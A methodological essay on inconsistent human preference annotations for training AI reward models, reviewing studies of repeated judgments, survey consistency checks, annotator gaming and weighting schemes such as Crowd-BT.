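An annotator facing a near-tie would also match about 50% of the time in both columns. A project can distinguish a near-tie from having no preference by making the difference between the responses larger. For example, if one response is made much more formal, an annotator who was torn between two levels of formality should start to answer consistently, while the answers of an annotator with no opinion about formality will stay random.

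### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for unsettled and changing preferences in existing AI data. One of the datasets it examined was PRISM, in which people chatted with language models and scored the responses on a scale up to 100. Some people scored the same response to the same message more than once. One person said "Hello" to a model, got a friendly offer of help, and scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

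Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 pairs of scores like these, in which the message, response and model were the same but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They sorted the pairs into four categories:

| Category | Pairs | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude | 25 (57%) | A correct answer about burying a geocache | 89, 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
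| Confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | A response that merely repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

The percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are. Ghafouri and colleagues examined only pairs with large differences, and they acknowledge that this rules out estimating a base rate. The table would be the same if people had scored thousands of other repeats almost identically. One erratic person can also supply several pairs, since someone who scores a greeting three times produces three pairs.

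Their broader figure for PRISM, 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%), has a different problem. In 70 of the 136, the person had sent the same message but received a different response, and may have had good reasons to score the two responses differently.

The categories depend on the researchers' judgment. They called a pair a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference the person might have about the content. All 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar messages ended up in this category, and they present this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But they assigned categories partly by type of content, so a strong link between the two was likely.

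The greeting could also fit other categories. The person may have given it 100 for being polite, 10 for being useless, and 50 because it hardly mattered, which would mean they constructed their preference from different criteria each time. They may also have been inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but someone like Ben, who skips 29% of his pairs, usually passes these checks.

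### Reworded prompts

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. It contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar requests that the same people had rated. They judged three pairs to be equivalent. Across these pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

In the most striking pair, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms. The same annotator gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

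Without exact repeats, we don't know how often ratings would have differed by 30 points if the wording had stayed the same. The averages help a little, because random variation should roughly cancel out:

| Pair | Average ratings | Differences above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

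The 15-point gap for the reactor pair is too large to be chance, so the wording affected the ratings. It is less clear whether it should have, because maximising power sounds more like an engineering goal than overriding controls does, and only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. For the security pair, large differences were almost as common, but the averages were nearly equal, as expected from noise. Wording may still have mattered there if it raised some annotators' ratings and lowered others'.

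Hardly anyone changed their rating of the Goldman Sachs questions much, perhaps because both were obviously harmless. Ratings close to zero also have little room to differ.

### Consistency and harsher ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points higher on average, which the researchers interpret as a bias toward leniency among inconsistent annotators.

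To measure inconsistency in this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, instead of repeating or rewording questions. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings, and they counted a high ratio as inconsistent. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful annotator should rate them differently.

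The scale's upper limit makes this worse. Suppose a lenient annotator rates five prompts on a theme 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. A strict annotator sees the same differences but would rate each prompt 40 points higher. Because the scale stops at 100, the strict ratings are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. Both annotators also rate five harmless prompts at 0. The lenient annotator's ratio is about 0.2 and the strict annotator's is about 0.03, although neither has contradicted themselves. Part of the link between consistency and harsher ratings may therefore come from the scale.

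The ratio also seems to depend more on the prompt than on the annotator. In a statistical model of the PluriHarms ratios, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between annotators (0.036 against 0.008).

The figure of 18.6% is also hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues drew panels of five annotators and labeled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half flipped the label on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be only 11%. The published figure may count both sets of flips, since 28 out of 150 is almost exactly 18.6%. The 11 flips are a useful comparison because they show that removing the more consistent annotators changes labels too.

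### Kidney choices over several sessions

A person with a settled preference can still change it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such changes from noise in a larger version of the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues. They analysed data from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

On the repeated pairs, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most stable when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and changed more often when their own priorities favoured the two patients about equally. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes are more than random noise. However, the Bradley-Terry model, in which changes are entirely random, also predicts more of them on close pairs.

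Comparing sessions over time is a better way to distinguish changing priorities from occasional mistakes. If people have fixed priorities and sometimes make mistakes, their answers from the first session should match those from the fifth as well as those from the second. Agreement should fall as the gap between sessions grows if their priorities drift. Like Boerstler and colleagues, Keswani and colleagues compared models of the same participant's choices in different sessions. They found that agreement fell only slightly with longer gaps (a rank correlation of −0.12).

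They then divided participants by how stable their repeated answers and fitted models were. As the sessions went on, the 196 people with more stable answers relied on fewer details and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them. This could be fatigue, or they could have worked out what they cared about. Those who finished all five sessions also scored the importance of each detail. These scores matched the choices worst among people with stable answers, because those people named more details than they seemed to use. That slightly favours fatigue, since someone who had decided that only one detail mattered would presumably say so. However, the difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05).

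Another 153 people had both unstable answers and unstable models. They appeared to use many details and to change how much weight they gave each one from session to session. As in the earlier kidney study, noise alone could produce this pattern. Keswani and colleagues report that the total change in these people's weights rose strongly over time, but they calculated this total by adding up the changes between sessions, so it could not have fallen.

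Prediction errors are more informative. In three of four tests, a model trained on these people's answers from one session got worse at predicting their later choices. Drifting priorities or increasing carelessness could explain the rise in errors, but constant noise could not, since it would produce frequent errors at a steady rate.

The design allows a more direct test, because each repeated pair appeared twice per session. If people's priorities change between sessions, their answers to the same pair should differ more often across sessions than within one, though memory could produce the same result.

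Interviews can show a preference changing as it happens. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 people explained aloud their choices about who should get a kidney, and four changed their view of which details mattered while doing so. One said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, then used them as a sign of quality of life. If only the choices were recorded, a change like this would look the same as a mistake.

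### Annotators who learn

Annotators also get better at their work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people look for 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery, in dialogues aimed at teenagers. Each annotator labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, and finally the first 30 again from scratch.

On average, annotators kept 65% of their original labels for a technique. Krippendorff's alpha between a person's first and second labels averaged 0.44. Markiewicz and colleagues point out that perfect self-agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence, since an annotator can't correct an early mistake without changing the label.

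Many of the changes went in one direction. The label "liking" became 25% less common, and "labeling", a more specific technique, became 46% more common. Random relabeling would have moved texts in both directions about equally. Still, the annotators may have picked up a shared habit rather than improved, and agreement between them barely rose (from 0.319 to 0.327).

Markiewicz and colleagues therefore tested whether the later labels were more useful to a language model. They gave 30 labeled examples to DeepSeek-V3.2 and had it label the texts from the middle of the project. Its overlap with the annotators' labels was 0.521 with examples from the first round and 0.536 with examples from the last. The gain is small and may not mean that the later labels were more accurate. After the first round, the annotators attended a session that cleared up questions about the task, so they shared an understanding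 of it in the middle and last rounds that they had lacked in the first.

The annotators included psychologists and teachers. Those whom the researchers classed as experts changed fewer labels than the others but showed more signs of improvement.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, two annotators rated the texts they had disagreed on most again after four months. Their second ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own first ratings (0.58 and 0.42), which could mean that they had learned a common standard. But their first ratings of all 1,000 texts had correlated at 0.63, so agreement may simply have returned to normal after the researchers selected the worst disagreements. One annotator also told the interviewer that several subjective texts in a row had made the next one seem more objective. The texts appeared in random order, so an effect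 like this could change a rating even if the annotator had learned nothing.

### The earlier answer, the later one, or neither

Asking a third time helps show whether a change was lasting. Suppose 40 annotators switch from response A to response B the second time they are asked. On the third, all 40 should pick B again if they all changed their minds, but only about 20 should if they were all wavering. If 30 pick B, roughly half of the changes were lasting, because the 20 who changed their minds would all repeat B and so would half of the other 20. This estimate will be too high if some annotators repeat B because they remember their second answer.

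The case for using the later answer is strongest when the annotator has learned something. Someone who now understands the guidelines, or has noticed a false claim, would not want the earlier answer to count. Keswani and colleagues make a similar argument for people who simplify their choices after working out what they care about.

If people simplify because they are tired, the earlier answer is better, since it came from considering all the details. The earlier answer may also be better when a project wants to predict how ordinary users will react, because users normally read a response once, and an annotator who has judged hundreds may have picked up standards that users don't share.

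Sometimes neither answer deserves priority. If an annotator has no opinion and answers at random, neither answer shows what they want, so choosing the later one doesn't help. If the annotator has a preference but wavers, both answers are evidence of it, and their average is more reliable than either. Annotators who are still forming a view may need more examples before a project can learn anything stable from them.

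Averages are harder to justify for constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts can be said to have a weak preference for it. But if that person picks A 90% of the time under one wording and 60% under another, the average is 75% only if the project used both wordings equally often. The person who rated the answer about Kanye West 87 and then 54 may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second, in which case the average of 70.5 reflects neither opinion.

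## Running the checks on a crowd without a facilitator

A company that buys annotation has to decide which of these checks are worth paying for. Suppose each annotator judges 1,000 pairs, and the company picks 50 of those pairs (5%) at random to check.

| Check on the 50 pairs | Extra judgments | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the pair in the same order | 50 | Random clicking, wavering | Always picking the left-hand or the longer response |
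| Repeat the pair with the order swapped | 50 | Random clicking, wavering, position effects | Always picking the longer response |
| Add a third response and compare it with both | 100 | Random clicking, some stable cycles | Any rule that ranks the responses, such as length |
| Add two responses and ask for ratios on all six pairs | 250 | Contradictory strengths of preference | Answering "equal" every time |
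| Rate both responses in a later session | 100 | Answers that depend on the form of the question | Any bias that ratings and choices share |

The figure for ratios assumes that annotators already give ratios in the main task. If they only pick a side, they have to judge the original pairs again, which brings the total to 300. The figure for ratings is also a minimum. The company can't interpret a gap between ratings and choices without repeating the 100 ratings and the 50 choices too, which brings that total to 250 extra judgments.

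Hui and Berberich's workers took 34 seconds per choice. At that speed, 50 extra judgments add 28 minutes to 9.4 hours of work, and 250 add almost two and a half hours. Some of that extra time also gives the company new preferences to train on.

Fifty repeats are too few to assess one annotator, as the section on repeated items showed. But with 100 annotators, the company has 5,000 repeats and can estimate average self-agreement to within two or three percentage points. A 5% sample is therefore enough to assess a dataset, but not to decide which annotators to pay.

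### Failure rates in choice surveys

Health researchers have run similar checks in discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose between described options, such as two treatments with different risks. Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019), in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, collected test results for 55 datasets from 21 researchers. The stability test, which repeats a question, had the highest failure rate. Only three datasets had a transitivity test. Nobody failed it, but that is too few datasets to conclude that cycles are rare.

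In several individual surveys, about a quarter of people failed this kind of test. *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications* reports that 23% of 161 Australians changed their answer to a repeated choice. In *Preferences Regarding Information Strategies for Digital Mental Health Interventions Among Medical Students*, 25% of 309 students failed a reliability test. *Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision‐Making* reports that 26% of 4,745 people in Switzerland failed a consistency test. Failure in that survey was more common among people with less education and lower health literacy.

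If all the Australian respondents had picked their usual answer 87% of the time, 23% would have failed a single repeat, so these rates don't mean that a quarter of respondents were careless.

Fewer people choose a dominated option. Of the same 161 Australians, 9% failed a test of this kind. In *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018) obtained data from 14 studies that included a dominated option. The share of people who chose it ranged from 0% to 21% across the studies. They used each study's fitted model to predict how many people would choose it because of ordinary noise, and only two studies had significantly more failures than predicted.

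That result is less reassuring than it seems. If many people click at random throughout a survey, the model fits badly and predicts more failures. In one study, the model predicted a 49% failure rate, so almost any result would have looked normal.

*The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* (2022) tested both kinds of question in four new surveys and found them unreliable for screening people. Root likelihood, which needs no extra questions, did better in all but one scenario. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a fitted model gives to a person's actual choices. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, their product is 0.13, and the root likelihood is the fourth root, 0.6. A model that gave every choice a 50% chance would score 0.5.

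An annotation company could calculate this at no extra cost by using its reward model as the fitted model. But this would penalise annotators with unusual tastes, as the quality estimates described earlier do.

### What an interviewer adds

An online form usually accepts contradictory answers without a follow-up question. Research with the EQ-5D-5L gives some idea of how much the missing interviewer matters. This questionnaire describes a person's health on five dimensions, such as mobility and pain, with five levels each. People value the health states using the time trade-off described earlier, with ten years in each state. In *Comparison of online and face-to-face valuation of the EQ-5D-5L*, Jiang, Shaw and colleagues (2020) gave this task to 1,134 Americans with an interviewer and to 501 online without one.

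| | With interviewer | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Did not give the worst state the lowest value | 12.2% | 41.3% |
| Gave at least one illogical pair of values | 31.8% | Over 60% |
| Finished every task in three steps or fewer | 3.7% | 15.8% |

The worst state has extreme problems on all five dimensions, so no other state should have a lower value. Its estimated value was −0.31 in the interviews, meaning worse than death, but 0.40 online, or 40% of the value of full health.

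The interviewer may not explain the whole difference, because Jiang and colleagues also recruited the two groups in different ways, and people interviewed in person received $30 while those online received the equivalent of a few dollars. Answering online probably doesn't explain it either. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* describes a study that moved its interviews online during the pandemic but kept the interviewers, and found no effect on people's answers.

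Rushing doesn't seem to be the main cause either. The median task took 47 seconds online and 50 seconds with an interviewer, and a pop-up asked online respondents to think more carefully if they finished in under 15 seconds. Misunderstanding is a more likely explanation. Interviewers judged that 72 of their respondents hadn't understood the task, and those respondents' values closely resembled the online ones.

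EQ-5D interviewers do only part of what a decision analyst does. According to *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway*, interviewers were told not to comment on illogical answers. They mainly explained the task and encouraged people to think about each state, work that may not require one interviewer per person.

*One-to-one versus group setting for conducting computer-assisted TTO studies* (Shah, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013) compared individual interviews in England with Dutch group sessions, in which 15 to 25 people worked at their own computers and three researchers helped when needed. Excluding the first task, the Dutch participants finished 46% of tasks within 30 seconds, compared with 27% in England. But their values were inconsistent in 10.7% of logically ordered pairs, not significantly more than the 8.3% in England. The two countries may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a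 few helpers can support many people. An annotation company could try offering similar help through live chat.

Instructions alone may be less effective. *A time trade-off study to determine health-state utilities of transplant recipients* replaced the interviewer with a video and a compulsory practice task, and still had to exclude a relatively high proportion of responses.

### Letting people remove their own answers

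Some EQ-5D interviews end with a feedback step. The screen shows the health states in the order implied by the person's answers, and the person can mark any answer that looks wrong. Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg and Greiner (2017), in *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off*, tried this with 100 people who had each valued ten states. Forty of them removed at least one answer, for a total of 67 out of 1,000. The share of inconsistent answers fell from 1.4% to 0.7%, and the step took an average of 3.4 minutes.

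Reviewing the list of their answers seems to have helped people find mistakes as well as contradictions. Only about 14 answers were inconsistent to begin with, so most of the 67 removals can't have been attempts to fix a contradiction. People apparently saw the list and realised that some of their consistent answers were wrong too. One participant said it helped because they couldn't remember all their earlier answers. However, interviewers had to push some people to review the list, and a few may have removed an answer because they thought the interviewer expected them to.

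Removing the 67 answers didn't significantly change the average values, but this doesn't show that those answers were accurate. Even if all of them had been too high by 0.3, removing them would have lowered the overall average by only about 0.02.

The feedback step has two drawbacks for annotation. People can remove an answer but can't replace it, so researchers don't learn which answer they would have given instead. Jiang and colleagues also left the step out of their online survey because it was too hard to explain without an interviewer. A ranking of three or four chatbot responses should be easier to explain than a ranking of health states, but annotators would first have to compare several responses to the same request.

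### Checking the interviewers

The EuroQol Group, which develops the EQ-5D, also monitors the people who conduct the interviews. Its software flags an interview if, for example, the interviewer spent less than three minutes explaining the practice example or the respondent finished the main tasks in under five minutes.

*Employing quality control and feedback to the EQ-5D-5L valuation protocol* (Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers used these reports in Indonesia. The software flagged 59% of the first 98 interviews, and the researchers discarded all 98. They then retrained the interviewers for a day and sent them regular feedback. The software flagged 3.6% of the next 168 interviews.

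Interviewers knew what the software measured, so they may have just learned to avoid flags. But the share of health states that respondents valued as exactly equal to death also fell from 28% to 4% after the retraining, which suggests that many respondents had not understood the task at first. There was no comparison group, and the reports don't record what anyone said.

Annotation companies could produce similar reports for the people who train their annotators. If one trainer's whole group has low self-agreement on clear pairs, the cause is more likely to be poor instructions than unusually careless annotators.

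### Prompts and follow-up questions

Software can also point out contradictions directly. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed 596 Cornell students which of their choices about retirement investments were inconsistent and let them reconsider. The revised choices were on average more consistent with almost all the rules tested. However, they could have become more consistent without getting closer to what the students wanted.

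In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. When a later choice broke one of those rules, participants could change the choice or withdraw their support for the rule. Many changed the choice, which is better evidence of a real mistake because they were applying a standard they had accepted. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that both this method and direct confrontation involve some "education" or "preaching", so participants may have learned what the researchers considered a good answer.

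An annotation project could test whether prompting annotators about their contradictions helps by asking them again later. Among annotators who saw the same pair twice and picked response A once and response B once, the software shows half of them both answers and asks which one they stand by. A month later, everyone judges a new pair that differs in the same way as the old one, so that they can't just repeat an answer they remember. If the answer people stood by predicts their new choice only 50% of the time, the prompt only made the data look more consistent. If it predicts 80% of the new choices, while the latest answer in the unprompted half predicts 50%, the prompt helped people work out what they prefer.

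Some surveys use automatic checks to turn people away. *Using a consistency check during data collection to identify invalid responding* describes an online survey that asked about cannabis use twice and compared the answers immediately. It screened out 45% of otherwise eligible people, who tended to use cannabis less often than those it kept. The researchers couldn't tell how many had been careless and how many had trouble remembering.

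A gentler option is to ask people to explain their choices. MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, put follow-up questions to the 34 respondents, out of 201, who failed a check. Between 38% and 42% gave reasons other than ignoring part of the information or taking a shortcut. Some explanations may be wrong, since people don't always know how they chose. For example, one of Tversky's participants thought he had made a mistake when he had probably been following a rule.

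This would add little annotation work. An annotator who matches on 40 of 50 repeats would get ten follow-up questions, each with a few options, such as "I misread one of them", "they are about equally good" and "I changed my mind". Annotators who fear losing pay will be reluctant to admit to misreading, so the company should promise not to penalise honest answers.

### Gaming the checks

An annotator who always picks the longer response can pass every check in the table. Repeats, order swaps and triples can't expose this rule, as the first section explained. If the annotator also rates responses by length, the ratings will agree with the choices. Ratio answers based on length can also multiply correctly, because a 400-word response is twice as long as a 200-word one and four times as long as a 100-word one.

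The rule also saves time. If comparing lengths takes 3 seconds, the annotator can finish 1,000 pairs in 50 minutes, compared with 9.4 hours at 34 seconds per pair. Linking pay to consistency would give annotators even more reason to use the rule.

Annotators can learn such rules from each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher found social networks where people share advice on getting into surveys and being paid for them.

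One way to look for the rule is to calculate how often each annotator picks the longer response. A cut-off is hard to set because some people do want more detail. MacDonald and colleagues faced this problem with respondents who always seemed to choose the option that was best on a single attribute. Each respondent made 12 choices and had to follow this pattern on 8 to 10 of them, depending on the attribute, before the model's estimated probability that they were using only that attribute reached 50%. MacDonald and colleagues concluded that a single rule of thumb may not be adequate.

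Planted pairs are a clearer test. The company can repeat a paragraph of a good response and pair the padded version with the original. Someone who reads both should rarely prefer the padded one, while someone who judges by length will pick it every time. Twenty such pairs add 2% to the work. These pairs won't catch an annotator who judges by the number of bullet points, so the company needs separate pairs for each shortcut it suspects.

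### Answers written by AI

An annotator can also ask a chatbot to choose instead of reading. According to the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks and gave internally consistent answers.

This shows that AI can pass the checks, but not how many people use it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies as likely AI-written, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, funded the study and made the tool. Westwood objected that outside researchers can't check it.

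The flagged responses were mostly poor, and the study's lead author thought they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Chatbots that the researchers ran for comparison did better than people on nearly all quality measures. Ordinary checks would therefore remove the scripted bots but favour chatbots over people.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood confuses people who get help from AI with programs that complete surveys by themselves, and that nobody has shown serious contamination in practice. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their distinction matters for annotation because the simplest way to cheat is for a real person with a genuine account to paste the two responses into a chatbot. A pairwise choice also leaves no written answer for a detection tool to examine.

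Shvets proposes treating overly stable answers as a possible sign of AI use, specifically when the labels in a supposedly human annotation are as stable as the segment boundaries. In the study of Sumerian myths, the expert's boundaries had a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 between readings, but the labels had only 0.17 to 0.29. Claude, Gemini and Qwen models did the same task ten times each, and their labels had kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. The expert's boundaries were much more stable than the labels in all three myths, while no model showed a large gap in every myth.

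The evidence for this test is thin. It comes from one person, and on one myth Gemini's gap (0.29) was almost the same as the expert's (0.30). The expert's readings were also five weeks to ten months apart, while the models repeated theirs almost immediately. Shvets argues that timing can't explain the expert's gap, because the boundaries and labels came from the same readings. But people may forget how they labeled a passage and still see the same natural breaks in the text. If so, a longer delay would widen the gap, and a person who repeated the task after an hour might have a gap as small as a model's.

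Perfect self-agreement on preferences is suspicious only if some of the pairs are close. Someone who gives their usual answer 95% of the time has less than a 1% chance of matching on all 50 repeats, but someone who does so 99% of the time has a 37% chance. A perfect score could also come from a good memory, firm tastes or the length rule. Chatbots are not always that consistent either. The two judges in Yagubyan's study departed from their usual verdict in about 14% of runs, so an annotator who copied their answers would match on fewer than 86% of repeats and could easily pass for a careful person.

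## What to do with inconsistent answers

A team that finds inconsistent answers can exclude the annotator, drop the pair, give the answers less weight, record the uncertainty, or ask again. Each option suits some causes of inconsistency and does harm for others.

### Excluding people

Researchers who exclude a person for failing a check assume that the person's other answers are worthless too. In *Deleting ‘irrational’ responses from discrete choice experiments*, Lancsar and Louviere (2006) asked whether such researchers are investigating preferences or imposing them. They argued that some answers that fail a test may still be rational, and that deletion can remove valid preferences, bias the sample and reduce statistical power.

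Some changed answers are normal under random utility theory, in which a choice depends on the value of each option plus a random component. The Bradley-Terry model is one example. According to Lancsar and Louviere, in *Conducting Discrete Choice Experiments to Inform Healthcare Decision Making*, economists attribute the random component to things the researcher didn't observe or measured badly, and psychologists attribute it to variation within and between people.

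Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the ‘irrational’*, asked people to think aloud as they chose. The tests classified some people as irrational although their spoken reasons made sense. For example, some assumed that a more expensive medical test would be of higher quality. Others cared so much about one feature that they chose on it alone, which looked like a shortcut.

Excluding inconsistent annotators also changes whose views count. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer plain explanations and 45 prefer technical ones. In the first group, 22 fail a consistency check, compared with 9 in the second, perhaps because the first group has less practice with such tasks. For the table, suppose everyone who passes always picks the style they prefer.

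| Treatment of the 31 who failed | Share of choices for plain explanations |
|---|---|
| Keep them, if they pick their preferred style 80% of the time | 52% |
| Keep them, if they click at random | 48.5% |
| Exclude them | 48% |

If the 31 inconsistent annotators are only noisy, excluding them reverses the majority. If they click at random, neither keeping nor excluding them recovers the true figure of 55%. A project that knows which groups lost more people can give the remaining members of those groups more weight, but this works only if the remaining members have the same preferences as those who were lost.

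Tervonen and colleagues also worry that exclusion removes people with weaker literacy or numeracy, which makes the results apply less well to the wider population. But in ten of the 28 studies they found with a dominated option, researchers checked whether excluding people changed the results, and none found that it did. In the Australian survey in *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, leaving out the 23% who changed a repeated answer didn't alter the relative size of the estimates either, and the researchers kept everyone.

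This evidence is weaker than it looks, because few people usually fail a dominated-choice test. If the excluded 5% differ from everyone else by 20 percentage points, removing them changes the average by only one point. The evidence also weakens the case for exclusion as well as the case against it, since excluding people does little good if the results stay the same.

Keeping every respondent can also cause errors. An earlier version of *Non-Trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data* (Hess, Rose and Polak, 2010) reports that inconsistent answers, together with answers from people who choose on one feature or never switch options, can significantly bias estimates such as the value of saving travel time. The published version criticises the usual ways of cleaning such data as ad hoc. MacDonald and colleagues addressed this bias by modelling people who seemed to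 choose on a single feature as separate groups. For the remaining group, two estimates differed significantly from those of a model that treated everyone alike.

How much harm careless annotators do depends on how they answer. Suppose 54% of careful annotators prefer a short response to a long one, and 10% of all annotators are careless. If the careless ones click at random, the short response still wins with 53.6% of choices. If they always pick the longer response, the short one loses with 48.6%. A self-agreement test would remove the annotators who click at random but not those who always pick the longer response.

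Fraud is a simpler case, because removing answers generated by a script doesn't discard any real person's preferences. *Identifying and Managing Fraudulent Respondents in Online Stated Preferences Surveys* (2025) treats fraud separately and presents an approach for identifying and verifying suspected cases.

### Excluding pairs

A project can keep all its annotators and drop problematic pairs. The memory study used only "much better" preferences, and HelpSteer2-Preference dropped tasks on which annotators disagreed widely. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million existing preference pairs to train a series of reward models. Their annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which response was better. In some of these pairs, both responses asked the user to clarify a vague question and differed only in wording.

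Dropping a pair with inconsistent answers loses little, but near-ties in general can be valuable. In the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical information that one answer gives about a score difference is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the better response. This is 0.25 when p is 55% and 0.03 when p is 97%, so an honest answer on a near-tie gives about eight times as much information about the size of the difference. A reward model also needs to make fine distinctions when developers use it to choose between several good responses from the same language model. However, if annotators answer at random without reading the responses, their answers on near-ties contain no information.

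Dropping pairs on which an annotator changed their answer also inflates the estimated score differences. Suppose the annotator picks A over B 60% of the time. They pick A twice with probability 36% and B twice with probability 16%, so A wins 36/52, or 69%, of the remaining pairs. A Bradley-Terry model trained on one answer from each remaining pair would estimate a score difference of 0.81 instead of 0.41. The estimate always doubles, because the score difference is the log of the odds, and keeping only matching answers squares the odds.

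The remaining labels are more often correct, which may help training. But the reward model will be overconfident about close calls, and the project loses 48% of these close pairs, compared with 6% of pairs where p is 97%.

When annotators disagree with each other, a dropped pair may reflect a real difference of opinion. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol, which gives annotators specific criteria for each pair, may not fully capture minority preferences.

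### Weighting annotators

Weighting keeps everyone's answers but lets some count for less. Chen, Bennett and colleagues proposed a well-known version, Crowd-BT, in 2013. It adds a reliability r for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(annotator picks A) = r × P(A over B) + (1 − r) × P(B over A).

An annotator with r = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, and one with r = 0.5 chooses at random. The formula is equivalent to the model of Aczel and colleagues described earlier, with q = 2r − 1, except that r can also fall below 0.5. Someone who reliably picks the worse response then provides useful information, because their choice counts as evidence for the other response.

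In principle, Crowd-BT accounts for hard pairs. Suppose a careful annotator judges 100 near-ties and picks the slightly better response in 55 of them. If the model correctly gives the better response a 55% chance of winning each pair, it estimates the annotator's reliability, r, as 1.

But the model has to estimate how close the pairs are, often from a few answers. Three people who guess on a near-tie all agree a quarter of the time, which makes the pair look clear. If the model wrongly expects the better response to win 80% of the time on these 100 pairs, it solves

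0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.55

and estimates r as 0.58. The careful annotator now appears to be little better than a coin toss. Even on an extremely clear pair, their answer can shift the odds that A is better by a factor of at most 0.58/0.42, or 1.4.

Bad luck can have the same effect even when the scores are right. On these pairs, each extra match raises the estimate of r by 0.1, so an annotator who matches on 50 pairs instead of 55 gets an estimate of 0.5. A perfectly careful annotator has about an 18% chance of scoring that low or lower. Projects can reduce the problem by giving every annotator some clear pairs and by keeping r close to the group average until enough evidence supports changing it.

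Using self-agreement itself as the weight would be worse, because it ignores how difficult each annotator's pairs were. Ana, who read everything but had many near-ties, would get the same weight as Ben, who skipped 29% of his pairs.

### Recording a probability

If an annotator picks A once and B once, the project can record a 50% preference for A instead of choosing a winner. With t as the recorded share for A and P as the reward model's prediction, the training penalty becomes

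−t × log P − (1 − t) × log(1 − P),

which is lowest when P = t. Training on all the answers separately leads to the same prediction, so recording the share keeps everything the repeats revealed about how often the annotator picks A. Taking a majority vote does not. Two answers for A and one for B would become a certain win for A, although the data suggest 67%.

Shares based on one or two answers are too extreme. A common correction adds one imaginary answer for each side, so two answers for A give it a share of 75% instead of 100%. The corrected share still overstates the preference on most near-ties, though by less than 100% would, and it understates the preference on clear pairs.

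Recording the share of answers that favor each response assumes that all the answers are evidence of the same preference, which is wrong if the annotator learned something between answers. A "tie" label makes the same assumption and doesn't show how many answers it came from.

### Asking again

More answers from the same annotator make no assumption about the cause, but they cost money. Suppose a project asks about a pair twice more and takes the majority of the three answers. If the annotator picks the better response with probability p each time, independently, the label becomes more accurate by

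p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

| Chance of picking the better response | Accuracy with one answer | Accuracy with the majority of three | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57.5% | 2.5 points |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 9.6 points |
| 97% | 97% | 99.7% | 2.7 points |

Extra answers help most when p is about 79%. On near-ties, they are almost as random as the first answer, and on clear pairs the first answer rarely needs correcting.

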